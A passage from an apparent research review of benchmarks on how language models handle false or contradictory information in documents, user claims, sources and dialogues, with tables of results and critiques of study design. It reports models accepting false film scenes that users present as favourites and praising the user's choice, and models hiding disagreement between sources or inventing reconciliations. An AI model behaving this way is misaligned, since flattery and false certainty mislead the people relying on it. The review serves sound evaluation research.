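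The researchers also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. Only these two models were less willing to do the task when other people would rely on the result. The share of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible false documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. The models rated the plausibility themselves, so part of this trend may just mean that a model doesn't object to what models find believable. Models objected far less often to documents that argued for the correct answer, so they weren't objecting to every document.

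*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% of the time when a highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. The model seems to have treated requests for facts as requests to report what the text said, for which following the text would have been correct.

### Scenes that aren't in the film

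A user can also slip a false statement into ordinary conversation. In a May 2026 article in Stuff, a researcher describes asking ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one.

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had each of five models write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films. The model later judged those statements without seeing its original labels. Finally, a user told the model that the scenes described in the two false statements were favourites. DeepSeek-Reasoner went along with 64.6% of the false scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%, GPT-5 with 13.3% and Grok 4 with 11.2%. Claude Opus 4 accepted very few.

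The comparison is partly controlled, because the statement stays the same while the way it comes up changes. In most of the failures, the model had correctly rejected the same scene when asked to check it, so ignorance of the film can't be the main cause. Gemini and DeepSeek also often praised the user's choice, which suggests a bias toward being agreeable.

But the final step used only false scenes, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. Results on the Hitler question hint at this problem. About 11.6% of the films contain a reference to Hitler, but Claude Opus 4 confirmed one in only 7.8%, so it must have failed to confirm some real ones. GPT-5 made the opposite error, confirming one in 46.1%. Adding true scenes to the test would show whether a model that resists false claims also accepts correct ones.

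### Sources that disagree

When two sources contradict each other, a model that picks one gives the user a false impression of certainty. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models report such disagreements. Annotators wrote 677 questions based on claims from climate and health fact-checking collections, in which some evidence supports a claim and other evidence refutes it. Of these questions, 269 had conflicting answers. One was how much warming greenhouse gases cause, for which the sources gave 0.45°C and 0.8°C. Questions came with an average of between five and six passages of about 250 words each.

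The table shows the percentage of conflicts that models reported, first when instructed only to answer from the sources and then when also instructed to point out conflicts.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to point out conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 79.7% |
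| o3 | 67.8% | 84.4% |

All eight models reported more conflicts with the second prompt, which means that many of their omissions were not failures to understand the sources. The instruction also slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without any conflict.

The models had the most difficulty when some answers to a question conflicted and others were compatible. On these questions they reported 46.0% of the conflicts on average, and the instruction raised this only to 53.3%. Noticing that sources disagree seems to be easier than working out which statements can't both be true.

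A person read 160 replies to the ordinary prompt and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty replies, the model chose one answer. In 17% it obscured the disagreement, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it invented something to reconcile the sources. An AI model calculated the main scores and agreed only moderately with a human judge, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

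### Contradictions within a text or conversation

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested contradictions using puzzles with no real-world content. Each puzzle had five rules, such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", leading from A to F. It also included the statements that A is true and C is false, which the rules make impossible. The model had to say whether F was true, false or indeterminate, and only "indeterminate" counted as correct.

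The seven models tuned to answer directly scored almost zero, while nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The researchers conclude that contradictions are much harder for models than long chains of rules, which most models followed through 128 steps.

That conclusion is doubtful for the direct-answer models, because the correct answer was "true" in every puzzle without a contradiction. A program that always answered "true" would score 100% on the long chains and 0% on the contradictions, close to what these models scored. The prompt also had no instruction to answer "indeterminate" if the rules conflicted, so a model could detect the conflict and still answer "true", since F does follow from A.

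The results from the reasoning models are better evidence about the effect of order. The researchers placed the contradicting statement before the rules in 20 puzzles and after them in another 20.

| Reasoning model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
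| gpt-oss-20b | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 5% |

Four models did much better when the contradiction came last, close to the question. Two others, DeepSeek-R1-14B and a version of Phi-4, did better when it came first. Order made little difference for gpt-oss-20b.

A later statement in a conversation may correct an earlier one, as when someone gives a new address, so Chao and colleagues count the later one as valid. But if a speaker gives two versions of a past event, the later one has no such priority, and the model should ask which is right. The benchmark in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) includes questions about a user's contradictory statements, worded like ordinary requests for information. This wording matters because models report far more conflicts when told to look for them, as Nachshoni and colleagues found.

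Whether a model notices a contradiction between turns depends partly on how it receives the earlier ones. *VISTA* (2025) tested models on dialogues in which one turn contradicts an earlier one. Adding the dialogue to the input of VISTA's fact-checking method raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 for GPT-5. *TWIST* (2026) tested GPT-4o with three ways of supplying earlier statements and showed that a high detection rate isn't enough.

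| What GPT-4o received | Contradictions flagged | Consistent statements left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from a dedicated memory system | 42% | 98% |
| Retrieved passages | 97% | 57% |
| The full history | 95% | 37% |

With the full history, GPT-4o caught nearly every contradiction but also wrongly flagged 63% of the consistent statements. The sensitivity measure d′ shows how well GPT-4o distinguishes contradictions from consistent statements, separately from how readily it says "contradiction". It is 1.85 for the memory system, 2.06 for retrieved passages and 1.31 for the full history. The first two values are close, so the memory system and the retrieved passages differ mainly in how readily GPT-4o says "contradiction". The prompts also differed, so the form of memory may not be the only cause of these differences.

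A model's earlier answers can make it harder for the model to accept a later contradiction. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about a video while receiving clues over several turns, some of which ruled out an answer the model had already given. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers didn't help. Its accuracy went from 58.0% to 54.7% on 300 dialogues. Removing or hiding those answers worked about as well as having the user say they were wrong, for both this model and GPT-4.1.
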